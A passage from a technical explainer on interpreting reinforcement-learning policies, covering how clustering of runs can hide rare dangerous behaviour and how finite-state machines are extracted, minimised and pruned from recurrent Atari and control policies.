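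The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between the two groupings by counting how often both put a pair of policies together or both keep it apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Most of the reported values were close to 0, so policies with similar returns were hardly more likely than others to belong to the same behaviour group.

Some of this disagreement may come from the way behaviour was measured. The five states do not record the action the policy took in them. The distance also compares the first state of one policy with the first of the other, and so on, so two policies with the same five states in a different order count as different. But videos of the policies showed differences that were not visible in the returns, such as slowing down to change lanes or keeping an unusually large gap.

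Osika and colleagues therefore search for groupings that work reasonably well on both measures. They score a grouping by its silhouette index, the average over all policies of

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a policy's average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the clusters are compact and well separated. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters groupings and keeps the best, returned ten options with different balances between returns and behaviour. Ordinary clustering offered four valid options, each good on only one measure.

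They scored each set of options out of 4 on how good and varied it was. Their method scored 2.45 in one environment, against 1.75 for ordinary clustering, and the two methods scored about the same in the other three. They have not tested whether the groupings help people choose, and they call user studies a critical next step.

### Whether the clusters are real

K-means returns as many clusters as we request, even when the points are evenly spread. Rules such as X-means or the eigenvalue gap choose the number automatically, but the result still depends on other choices the researcher has made. Rishav and colleagues adjusted λ in each environment until the clusters were easy for people to interpret, so the clusters' interpretability is weaker evidence that the method has discovered something.

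Changing the encoding can matter as much. Remman and Lekkas found 17 clusters in the original 64 dimensions and 42 after reducing the data to 13 dimensions. They preferred the 42 because many of the 17 contained several behaviours. When one of the 42 also seemed mixed, they attributed this to the policy acting inconsistently. The clustering could equally have grouped different behaviours together, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a plot of the clusters.

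One way to check a clustering is to cluster different random samples of the same runs and measure, for example with the adjusted Rand index, how consistently the runs they share are grouped. Another is for a different team to repeat the study. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated Deshmukh and colleagues' study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, and found only partial support for the claim that runs in the same cluster share similar patterns.

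However, clusters can be very stable and still reveal little about the agent's strategy, as they would if the encoder mainly recorded each run's length. Resampling can expose accidental clusters, but we need other tests, such as Remman and Lekkas's forced actions, to learn whether the groups matter for behaviour.

Even a sound cluster can have a misleading representative. Osika and colleagues suggest showing users the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Suppose a robot passes one metre to the left of a pillar in 49 runs and one metre to the right in another 49, and hits the pillar in the remaining 2. If we put all 100 runs in one cluster and measure distance by where the robot passes, each collision has a total distance of 98 metres to the other runs, while each safe run has 100. The medoid is a collision because the collisions lie between the two common behaviours,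 even though the robot avoids the pillar in 98% of runs.

### A danger in one run in a hundred

The opposite error is more worrying because it can hide a rare behaviour in a large cluster. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 deliveries, half through the left aisle and half through the right. In each aisle, it drives slowly on half the runs and fast on the rest. On ten of the left-aisle runs, five slow and five fast, it fails to stop for a person.

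Say the encoder places the aisles 10 units apart, slow and fast runs 1 unit apart, and the dangerous runs 3 units from safe ones. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between runs and their cluster's centre. Splitting a cluster into groups of n₁ and n₂ runs whose centres are d apart lowers this total by

n₁n₂d² / (n₁ + n₂)

With two clusters, the algorithm separates the aisles. For a third, it has these options:

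| Possible split | Group sizes | Distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast runs in one aisle | 250 and 250 | 1 | 125 |
| Dangerous and safe runs in the left-hand aisle | 10 and 490 | 3 | 88.2 |

The third cluster separates slow runs from fast ones in one aisle, a harmless difference, even though the dangerous runs are three times as far from the safe ones as slow runs are from fast. They would have to be about 3.6 times as far for the third cluster to isolate them instead. The fourth cluster separates runs by speed in the other aisle, and only the fifth isolates the dangerous runs. A real robot's runs would vary in many other ways, and the fifth cluster could capture one of those differences instead.

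With two, three or four clusters, every medoid is a safe run. Showing several random runs from each cluster helps only a little. If a supervisor watches five of the 500 runs from the left-hand aisle, the chance of seeing a dangerous one is about 10%. If the team had recorded only 100 deliveries, there would be a 37% chance that none was dangerous.

Some methods also rule out very small clusters. Osika and colleagues require at least two policies in each, so a policy unlike all the others must join a cluster anyway. In the compromise they examined most closely, one cluster contained three fast policies. Two overtook flexibly, while the third always kept a large distance from the car in front, which Osika and colleagues warn could be dangerous on a real road. A user who saw only one of the flexible policies would not learn about the third.

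TRACLUS labels segments with too few neighbours as noise and leaves them out of the clusters. Remman and Lekkas moved these segments into the nearest cluster to get a complete map of the policy's behaviour. For a safety check, it would be better to keep them separate and examine them first.

When we already know which behaviour would be dangerous, we can measure it directly, without clustering. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and Nakar, 2026) defines a behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes and specifies a measure for it in advance. For the warehouse robot, we could count the runs in which it fails to stop for a person. The ten such runs would give a rate of 1%, however the other 990 were grouped.

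## Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

Grouping whole runs can show that a corridor agent turns left after a left cue, but not how the agent remembers the cue across 49 blank cells. A finite-state machine can show this because it has a limited number of memory states. If we can find a small machine that behaves like a recurrent policy, we can read the policy's memory from a diagram instead of a vector of numbers. Researchers first built such machines in the early 1990s, from networks that classified strings of symbols.

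### Automata from networks that read strings

Suppose a network reads strings of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to reject any string that contains three 0s in a row. The task needs only four memory states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three in a row have occurred. A finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings in this way is called a deterministic finite automaton. The sets of strings that such automata can recognise are called regular languages.

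Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this language as their example. They observed that the hidden states of a trained network tend to form clusters, and they supposed that the clusters correspond to the states of an automaton. Their method finds the automaton as follows:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N boxes.
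2. Start from the network's initial hidden state and feed in each possible symbol. If the hidden state lands in a new box, add a state to the automaton. If it lands in a box that the search has already visited, add only an arrow.
3. Repeat from each new box until no more appear.
4. Merge states that accept and reject the same continuations.

Different values of q can produce different automata, so Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest one that classifies every training string correctly. They tested this rule on 25 networks with eight hidden units each. The networks had learned a ten-state automaton's language from 1,000 example strings. On new strings of 1,000 digits, the networks misclassified 4.6% on average, while the automata chosen by the rule misclassified only 0.02%.

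The automata were therefore much better at the task than the networks they came from. This is useful for learning the language, but it makes the automata less accurate as explanations of the networks, because they leave out the mistakes that the networks make when their hidden states drift over long strings.

We have good reasons to expect the clusters. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, cite a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to match the language's automaton. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how this organisation develops during training. Their network was trained to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, which requires two states.

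At first, the network developed a separate hidden state for almost every training string. Once it fitted the training data, many of these states merged, and the network began to answer correctly on strings far longer than any it had trained on. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. If two nearby hidden states should produce the same output and one already does, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. All 103,460 merged pairs required the same outputs for every possible continuation of the input string.

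But dividing the space into boxes is impractical for larger networks. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried it with just two intervals per unit. Even their smallest networks had 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a million billion. The search did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

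Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton by querying a teacher, which here is the trained network. To answer a membership query, they run the network on a string and see whether it accepts. An equivalence query requires checking whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. No practical test can settle that, so they approximate the answer.

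To do so, they build a second, rough automaton from the network's hidden states, starting with the whole space as a single region. They search for a string on which the two automata disagree and run it through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* revises it using the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions. This continues until the two automata agree or time runs out.

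Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages of 0s and 1s long used as a benchmark. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven, in under two seconds each. The counterexamples also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on its test set, yet it accepted "25.net". But the method could not find a good automaton for that network. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

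### From strings to images

Both methods rely on a small, fixed alphabet, because they try every symbol from every state. A policy that plays a video game receives images, and there are far too many possible images to try. Membership queries are also less useful in a game. We can feed a network any string of 0s and 1s, but most image sequences we could construct could never occur in play, so we would learn little about the policy from the network's response to them.

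Large observation and action spaces are still a difficulty, and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives them as a reason to look beyond automata learning. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) still use a modified L* for robots, but first cluster the robots' observations into a finite alphabet. Ginn and colleagues still extract machines by clustering hidden states, but their networks take letters and grammatical tags as input. The researchers also chose a simple type of recurrent network over the gated types common in reinforcement learning, partly because gated networks make extraction harder.

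A policy also has to output an action at every step, whereas an automaton only accepts or rejects a whole string.

### The corridor agent as a Moore machine

A Moore machine, named after Edward F. Moore, who described it in 1956, attaches an output to every state. When it represents a policy, it consists of:

- a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state
- a finite set of observation symbols
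- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for a state and a symbol
- a function π, which gives the action for each state.

At each step, the machine receives an observation oₜ, moves to the state hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and performs the action π(hₜ). This is the same cycle as in a recurrent network, except that h is now one of a few named states. In a Mealy machine, the output also depends directly on the current input.

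For the corridor agent we can build the machine by hand. It needs four observation symbols (left cue, right cue, blank cell and junction) and five states:

| State | Action | Left cue | Right cue | Blank cell | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Remember-left | Remember-right | – | – |
| Remember-left | Forward | – | – | Remember-left | Turn-left |
| Remember-right | Forward | – | – | Remember-right | Turn-right |
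| Turn-left | Turn left | – | – | – | – |
| Turn-right | Turn right | – | – | – | – |

Suppose the first cell shows a right cue. The machine moves from Start to Remember-right and goes forward. It stays in Remember-right through all 49 blank cells, going forward each time, and at the junction it moves to Turn-right. The return is 0.49 with either cue. Start needs no action because the machine leaves it before its first action.

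In cell 30, the agent goes forward whichever cue it saw, but the machine is in a different state for each cue. The machine needs only five states for a corridor of any length, because the agent doesn't need to track its position.

Only six of the 20 entries contain a next state. The others are blank because those combinations never occur. For example, the agent never sees a cue in the middle of the corridor.

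### Quantised bottleneck insertion

We could build this machine because we knew what the agent had to remember. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) proposed a way to obtain such a machine from a trained network when nobody knows what the agent has to remember. They presented the method at a conference in 2019 and said it was, to their knowledge, the first for finding finite-memory versions of recurrent policies.

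Their main tool is the quantised bottleneck network. It is a kind of autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Here each unit in the middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. A middle layer of four units therefore has 3⁴ = 81 possible codes. The conversion takes six steps:

1. **Collect data.** Run the trained policy and record two vectors at every step: the hidden state h, and the features f that the network computes from the image before updating h.
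2. **Train two autoencoders.** One learns to reconstruct the hidden states and the other the features. This is much easier than training a recurrent network, because neither autoencoder has to learn how one step affects later ones.
3. **Insert them into the policy.** The features now pass through one autoencoder on their way to the recurrent part of the network. The hidden state passes through the other before the network uses it at the next step. If both reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the policy would behave exactly as before.
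4. **Fine-tune if necessary.** When reconstruction errors lower the score, train the converted network to reproduce the probabilities that the original gave to every action.
5. **Record the transitions.** Run the converted network and note each code for the hidden state, the feature code that follows, the next hidden-state code and the action. The p different hidden-state codes become the machine's states, the q feature codes become its observation symbols, and the transitions fill in a table with p rows and q columns.
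6. **Minimise.** Merge states to get the smallest machine that behaves the same on the recorded transitions, then merge observation symbols that have the same effect.

The first difficulty is getting the middle layer to use the value 0. The usual function for keeping a unit's output between −1 and 1 is tanh, which is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. A small change in the input therefore moves the output away from 0. Koul and colleagues used this function instead:

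φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At zero, the first term has a slope of 1.5 and the second a slope of −1.5, so they cancel and the curve is flat. For large positive or negative inputs, the curve still approaches 1 or −1. An input of 0.2 gives about 0.03, where tanh would give 0.20. If the program then rounds to the nearest of the three values, inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 become 0, whereas with tanh only those between about −0.55 and 0.55 do.

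Rounding also makes the encoder hard to train. Neural networks learn by working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a small change usually leaves a rounded value the same, so the encoder would get no signal. Koul and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, citing *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013). The network still rounds when it computes its output, but during learning they treat the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1.

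In step 4, they also tried training the converted network only to choose the same action as the original. Matching all the original's action probabilities was significantly more stable, and it provides more information because the probabilities show whether the original policy strongly preferred an action or nearly chose another.

The last two steps matter in the corridor because a network's hidden state may record the agent's position as well as the cue, as Lambrechts and colleagues found in a similar maze. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole hidden state, so it might produce about a hundred codes, one for each combination of cue and position. Minimisation can then merge the codes for the 50 corridor cells that follow a left cue, because position never changes what the agent does.

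Minimisation can even reduce our five-state machine to four. Start has no action of its own, and its table entries never conflict with Remember-left's, so the two can merge. The machine stays in the combined state after a left cue or a blank cell, moves to Remember-right after a right cue, and turns left if it reaches the junction in the combined state. It therefore turns left unless it has seen a right cue. This is correct in every run, but one state now represents both having seen a left cue and having seen no cue yet. Danesh, Koul and colleagues later criticised minimisation for merging situations that a person would keep apart (*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, 2020).

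The earlier methods, by Omlin and Giles and by Weiss and colleagues, built a separate automaton beside the network. With quantised bottleneck insertion, Koul and colleagues made the memory discrete inside the network, so they could correct errors with ordinary training. They also tried training networks with discrete memory from scratch, but could not get one to play Atari games well.

### Tests with known answers

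Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they already knew the smallest machine. In their Mode Counter tasks, the environment is always in one of four modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the mode. The agent doesn't see the mode, only a number between 0 and 1 that may or may not reveal it. It receives a reward at the end of the episode only if every action was correct.

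In the version called Amnesia, the number always reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the number never reveals the mode, but the modes follow a fixed sequence that the agent can learn and count through. In Tracker, the number reveals the mode only when a mode begins, so the agent has to remember the mode and count the steps until the next one.

For each version, the researchers tried four combinations of middle-layer sizes, with four or eight units for the hidden state and four or eight for the features:

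| Task | What the agent must use | Smallest machine | Times recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | Observations | 4 states, 4 symbols | 4 of 4 |
| Blind | Memory | 10 states, 1 symbol | 4 of 4 |
| Tracker | Both | 10 states, 4 symbols | 3 of 4 |

The exception was Tracker with four units in each middle layer. It scored 98%, and its machine had 50 states instead of ten. The score was perfect with either autoencoder inserted alone, so the drop came from their combined errors. Fine-tuning did not help in that case, but it raised the score from 78% to 100% in one of the Blind tests.

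They also converted networks trained on the Tomita grammars, treating "accept" and "reject" as two actions. The inputs were already discrete, so only the hidden state needed an autoencoder, whose middle layer had 8 or 16 units. The method recovered the known smallest machine in 11 of 14 tests.

Two of the three failures were on the sixth grammar, which accepts a string if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough for this, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The original network got one of its 100 test strings wrong, so some of the extra states may reflect what it had learned, while the rest may come from errors in the conversion.

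The other, clearer failure is on the fifth grammar, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Its smallest machine has four states, and the original network was 100% accurate. With 16 units in the middle layer, the method recovered the four states, but with eight it produced 115, and accuracy fell to 96%. Koul and colleagues include this result in their table, but their text mentions only the sixth grammar as an exception.

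The smaller middle layer probably led to a larger machine because reconstruction errors sent the network to wrong states, which created differences in behaviour that minimisation had to preserve. The same happened in Tracker. An unexpectedly large machine can therefore be a sign of a faulty conversion rather than a complicated policy.

Weiss and colleagues' method did better on these grammars, recovering all seven, although from different networks. It is probably the better choice for a network that reads a few symbols, but quantised bottleneck insertion can also handle images.

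### Six Atari games

For the Atari games, nobody knew in advance what the machines should look like. The agents saw 80×80 greyscale images and had 32 hidden units. The middle layers were much larger than before, with 64 or 128 units for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the features. Even 64 units allow about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but the converted networks used fewer than 3,000.

To give the autoencoders varied examples, the researchers let the agent play normally for a random number of steps, then replaced some of its moves with random ones. These are the results across the four combinations of sizes:

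| Game | Original score | Score after conversion | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

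In four games, the converted policies matched or nearly matched the originals' performance. The smallest Pong machine had ten observation symbols and three states, one for each action available to the agent, and still achieved the maximum score of 21.

Even after fine-tuning, the Breakout policies lost at least 45% of their score and the Space Invaders policies at least 21%. Fine-tuning had helped a lot, since the Breakout policies scored only 25 to 85 points just after the autoencoders were inserted. Koul and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to rare parts of the games that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board of bricks. The converted policy, unlike the original, did not press it, and the game timed out.

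A single omitted action therefore accounts for much of the loss. Training minimises the autoencoders' average error, and a moment that occurs once in a long game hardly affects that average. The random moves may have made that moment even rarer, because an agent that often moves at random is less likely to clear the board. Koul and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that capture such rare but critical states.

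Agreement on actions would have predicted reward poorly here, as it did for the rules that Terra and colleagues extracted, because the fire button would have counted as only one disagreement among thousands.

Minimisation made the machines far smaller without changing any of the scores. Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always lead to the same images, so a machine that reproduces the recorded transitions will replay the same game and get the same score. One of the Pong tables had 380 rows and 374 columns, or about 142,000 entries, most of them probably blank. We cannot tell from the unchanged scores how the smaller machines would respond to an image that was not in the recordings.

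### Three ways of using memory

Koul and colleagues found the same three kinds of policy in Atari games as in their Mode Counter tasks, and we can recognise each from the transition table.

In the Pong machine, each observation symbol leads to the same next state from every state. The policy is therefore reactive, meaning the present observation alone determines the action, as in Amnesia.

The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation symbol, so nothing on the screen can affect what they do. Their policies are open-loop, as in Blind, which means they perform a fixed sequence of actions. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent performs an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play.

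The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations, as in Tracker. The corridor machine does too, because its turn at the junction depends on its current state.

The evidence is strongest for the open-loop policies. In Bowling and Freeway, the feature autoencoder gave every image the same code, even before minimisation. The recurrent part of the converted network therefore received the same input at every step. It still kept its full score without fine-tuning, so the agent did not need information from the screen to achieve that score.

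For Pong, the machine shows that the agent could have played these games without memory, but it doesn't show whether the original network used memory. Before minimisation, the Pong machines had almost as many observation symbols as states, so many symbols may have occurred in only one state. If so, the recordings could not show whether the agent would have responded differently to the same symbol in another state. A direct test would be to reset the network's hidden state at every step and see whether the score fell.

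Koul and colleagues did not work out what the states and symbols of the Atari machines mean, so we know that the Breakout policy remembers something but not what it remembers. We could name a state in the corridor machine "Remember-left" because we built that machine ourselves. An extracted machine has only numbered states, and someone has to study the images that lead to each state to work out what it means.

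These findings also come from small agents from 2018 and 2019 that played games without any randomness. A policy can succeed in such a game by repeating one sequence of moves, so agents that face more varied situations may need much larger machines. This happened in *A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019), which adapted the method to an underwater platform that had to hold position against changing forces. The minimised machine still had too many states to interpret, so Lu and Liu kept only the ones that the controller visited under several different patterns of force.

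## Why the smallest machine can be hard to interpret

Minimisation cut the corridor agent's machine from five states to four by merging Start with Remember-left. The agent behaves exactly as before, but a reader of the four-state machine would conclude that the agent remembers a left cue before it has seen any cue. Machines extracted from game-playing agents have the same problem on a larger scale.

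### What the blank entries allow

The five-state machine is incompletely specified, because 14 of the 20 entries in its table are blank. Under the usual rule, given in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022), such a machine may output anything after reaching a blank entry. Two states are therefore compatible unless some sequence of observations, with entries filled in for both, leads them to different actions, so a blank can never prevent a merger.

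Start has no filled entries in common with either Remember state, so it is compatible with both. It also has no action of its own, so it is even compatible with the two turning states, whose rows are empty. The other four states are all incompatible with each other. The two Remember states lead to different turns at the junction, and every other pair differs in its action. Four states are therefore the minimum, and Start can merge with any of them:

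| Start merges with | What the starting state seems to mean | If the first cell shows no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Remember-left | The agent remembers a left cue | It turns left |
| Remember-right | The agent remembers a right cue | It turns right |
| Turn-left | The agent has just turned left | Unspecified |
| Turn-right | The agent has just turned right | Unspecified |

Perkowski (1997), in *The current approaches to state minimization*, notes that an incompletely specified machine can have several smallest versions, while a fully specified one has only one, apart from the names of its states. This is because two states in an incompletely specified machine can both be compatible with a third but not with each other. Start is compatible with both Remember states, but they are not compatible with each other, so Start has to be merged with one or the other. This can't happen in a fully specified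 machine, so its states divide into groups in only one way.

Finding a smallest version is also much harder when entries are blank. Renkin and colleagues' program first looks for a set of mutually incompatible states, since each will need its own group. In the corridor there are four such states. The program then uses a logic solver to check whether that many groups are enough. Every state must belong to a group, the states in a group must share a possible output, and each input must take all of them into a single group. None of these conditions concerns what a state means. If the solver finds no solution, the program adds a group and tries again.

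That is fine for Renkin and colleagues, whose machines are designs for circuits. Fewer states make a smaller circuit, and any output is acceptable where the specification doesn't require a particular one. But a blank in an extracted machine means nobody has seen what the network does there. If the cue were missing, the real agent would still do something at the junction, but two of the four machines predict opposite turns, and no evidence supports either prediction.

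More recordings would fill in some blanks, but not all. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, point out that an agent's own moves limit what it observes next, so some transitions may never occur on any valid input to a task. They trained small neural controllers to do arithmetic and to simulate simple computers, using recordings of an expert program's actions. They extracted finite-state machines from the controllers and proved that the machines follow the expert's algorithm. They could prove this because they had written the expert program themselves, whereas we have no such algorithm to compare with a machine extracted from an Atari policy.

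Even without blanks, the smallest machine may not show how the network organises its memory. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a network to track whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even, it ended up with far more than the two states the task requires. States it reached after short strings tended to stay separate, even when they required the same outputs from then on. Minimising gave the correct two-state machine, which shows what the network computes but not how many states it uses.

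One compromise is to merge two states only if the network's hidden vectors for them are also close together. Another is not to merge states at all.

### Simplifying the drawing

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, took the second approach after struggling to interpret minimised Atari machines. In the smallest machine for Ms Pac-Man, a single state covered the opening of the game, a quiet moment in the middle, a nearby ghost, and a maze with little food left. They compare such a machine to the shortest possible program for a task, which is rarely the easiest to understand.

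They extracted machines by quantised bottleneck insertion, as Koul and colleagues had, but kept all the states and simplified only the diagram:

- Sequence reduction replaces a chain of states, each with only one possible next state, with a single arrow labelled with the number of steps.
- Loop unrolling straightens out a loop that the agent goes round only once per visit, so that sequence reduction can then shorten it.
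- Parallel reduction combines several arrows between the same two states into one, labelled with the number of observation symbols.
- Start-up and termination reduction uses a single arrow for the periods at the beginning and end of a game when actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these periods begin and end.

What remains are mainly the decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states.

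If the corridor agent's network has a separate memory state for each combination of cue and position, the full machine has 103 states: Start, 50 forward states for each cue, and two turns. Only Start is a decision point, so sequence reduction leaves two arrows from it, one for 50 moves forward and a left turn, the other for 50 moves forward and a right turn. The diagram makes it easy to see that the whole route depends on the cue. The five-state machine has three decision points, because the next move from each Remember state also depends on whether the agent sees a blank cell or the junction.

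The 103-state machine suggests that the agent counts its steps, while the five-state one suggests that it watches for the junction. The junction in this corridor always comes after 50 moves, so recordings can't show which explanation is right.

### What differs between two observations

To find what in the observation determines the agent's next state at a decision point, Danesh and colleagues compare two observations, o₁ and o₂, that led from that point to different next states. They call this differential saliency, and use it instead of mapping what affected a single action.

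The program compares the codes that the observation autoencoder gives the two images and finds the units whose values differ. For each of these units, it uses a technique called integrated gradients to divide the difference among the pixels. This technique normally compares an image with a blank one, but here the second observation takes the place of the blank. The pixels' contributions S_i then add up to the whole difference:

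Σ S_i = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

where f is the unit's value just before rounding. Averaging the size of these contributions over all the units that differ gives the final map. At the corridor's Start, the map would highlight the cue.

### Removing branches

A highlighted feature may determine which branch the agent takes without affecting its score. In the Atari machines, Danesh and colleagues found branches that depended on nearly identical images, and branches that led to very similar sequences of states. They suspected that many decision points were accidents of training. Branching on an irrelevant detail doesn't lower a network's score if the network learns to play well on both branches.

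To test this, they used functional pruning:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least-used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most-used branch instead.
3. Run the changed machine and measure its score.
4. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise leave it out, and go on to the next candidate.

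This reduction, unlike the earlier ones, can change what the agent does. In the corridor, removing the branch for the right cue would make the agent turn left every time. Its average return would fall from 0.49 to −0.51, so the program would restore the branch.

But the test depends on how often each situation comes up. If only one run in 200 had a right cue, removing the branch that handles it would lower the average return by just 0.01, the same amount as one wasted step. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program would remove the agent's only correct response to a right cue. People who use pruning to look for dangerous behaviour would have to measure the worst runs as well as the average.

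### What the reductions and pruning found

Danesh and colleagues studied seven Atari games without randomness and three control tasks with random starting conditions. These are their results for one choice of autoencoder sizes per task:

| Task | States before pruning | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
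| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.5 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari machines could lose every decision point without losing any score. What remained was an open-loop policy.

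Pong shows how the steps work together. The agent wins each point with much the same shot. After the reductions, its machine had one decision point. The agent reached it once in each point of the game and then entered one of three loops. The images that led into two of these loops were almost identical. Differential saliency highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, and a close look showed that the ball was in a very slightly different place. The ball starts from slightly different positions on odd and even points. Pruning left only one loop, and the agent still won 21–0. Someone who saw an ordinary saliency map with the ball highlighted might have thought that the agent was tracking the ball to hit it.

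The results also held for stronger agents. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same games with R2D2, a newer training algorithm whose agents scored about 10,000 in Ms Pac-Man and over 380,000 in Seaquest. They could again remove every decision point from all 14 resulting machines, two per game, without lowering the score.

In CartPole and Acrobot, the remaining decision points make sense. The CartPole machine pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes it right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger another switch. The Acrobot machine builds momentum by applying torque one way until the lower link can't swing any higher, then reversing it. The smallest Acrobot machine, however, has an arrow from every state to every other, and Danesh and colleagues could not work out from it how the agent swings the arm.

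The Lunar Lander machines still had 184 and 230 decision points after pruning, for the two choices of autoencoder sizes, which is too many to give much insight. The original machines scored 180.5 and 204.9, and the pruned ones scored 172.2 and 197.3. The minimised machines scored lower, at 165 and 147, although minimisation is supposed to preserve behaviour.

Danesh and colleagues do not explain this drop, but blank entries may be the cause. Lunar Lander starts differently each time, so new runs can reach combinations of state and observation that the recordings did not contain. The minimised machine's responses to these combinations may result only from mergers. The minimised machines kept their full scores in the deterministic Atari games, where every run can repeat the recorded one. Chance could also explain some of the drop, since Lunar Lander scores vary from one landing to the next.

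### Two readings of Pong

Koul and colleagues interpreted their smallest Pong machine as a policy that needs observations but no memory, whereas Danesh and colleagues found a Pong policy that needs only memory. The two teams trained different networks, but even a single network could support both interpretations.

Suppose a game lasts four steps and always shows images A, B, C and D in that order, and the agent moves left, left, right and left. One machine for this agent has four states in a row and no decision points, so the agent seems to play from memory and ignore the screen. Minimisation merges the three states that move left, because no image appears in more than one of them. This leaves two states, Left and Right. Image C leads to Right and the others lead to Left, so the agent now seems to react to the screen without using memory.

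Both machines play the same game. In a deterministic game, a given step always comes with the same image and the same hidden state, so we can write the action as a function of the step, the image or the hidden state, as long as moments that require different actions look different.

Minimisation makes a machine look more dependent on observations than it was. The machine for one R2D2 Boxing agent had 1,320 states and no decision points. After minimisation it had 15 states, all of them decision points. In ten of the 14 R2D2 machines, minimisation increased the number of decision points while greatly reducing the number of states.

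However, keeping the full machine can make a policy look less dependent on observations than it is. The Boxing machine in the table had 1,097 states and 1,095 observation symbols, so it is little more than a record of one game. If every moment gets its own code, no state occurs with two different observations, and the diagram is a straight line even for an agent that reacts to every move its opponent makes.

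### Needing the screen and using it

Successful pruning also doesn't show that the network ignored the information removed. Suppose we tested the corridor agent only on runs with a left cue. We could remove the branch for the right cue without any loss, although the agent still reads the cue and would turn right if the cue were right. In Pong, the original machine took different loops on odd and even points, so the image affected its actions. The pruning showed only that the machine could win those games without that information.

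In a deterministic game, some open-loop policy must match the agent's score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the networks had not simply learned a fixed sequence. Most of them branched on observations. Yet the machine could take the same branch every time and score just as well, which is surprising because one would expect the branching to have a strategic purpose.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment (2017)* shows how much a fixed sequence of moves depends on the game being deterministic. It compares a deep Q-network with the Brute, an algorithm that records every sequence it has tried and follows the best one, with occasional random moves to look for improvements. The paper tests both first in the ordinary games and then with "sticky actions", where the game ignores the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one.

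| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | Deep Q-network, ordinary | Deep Q-network, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
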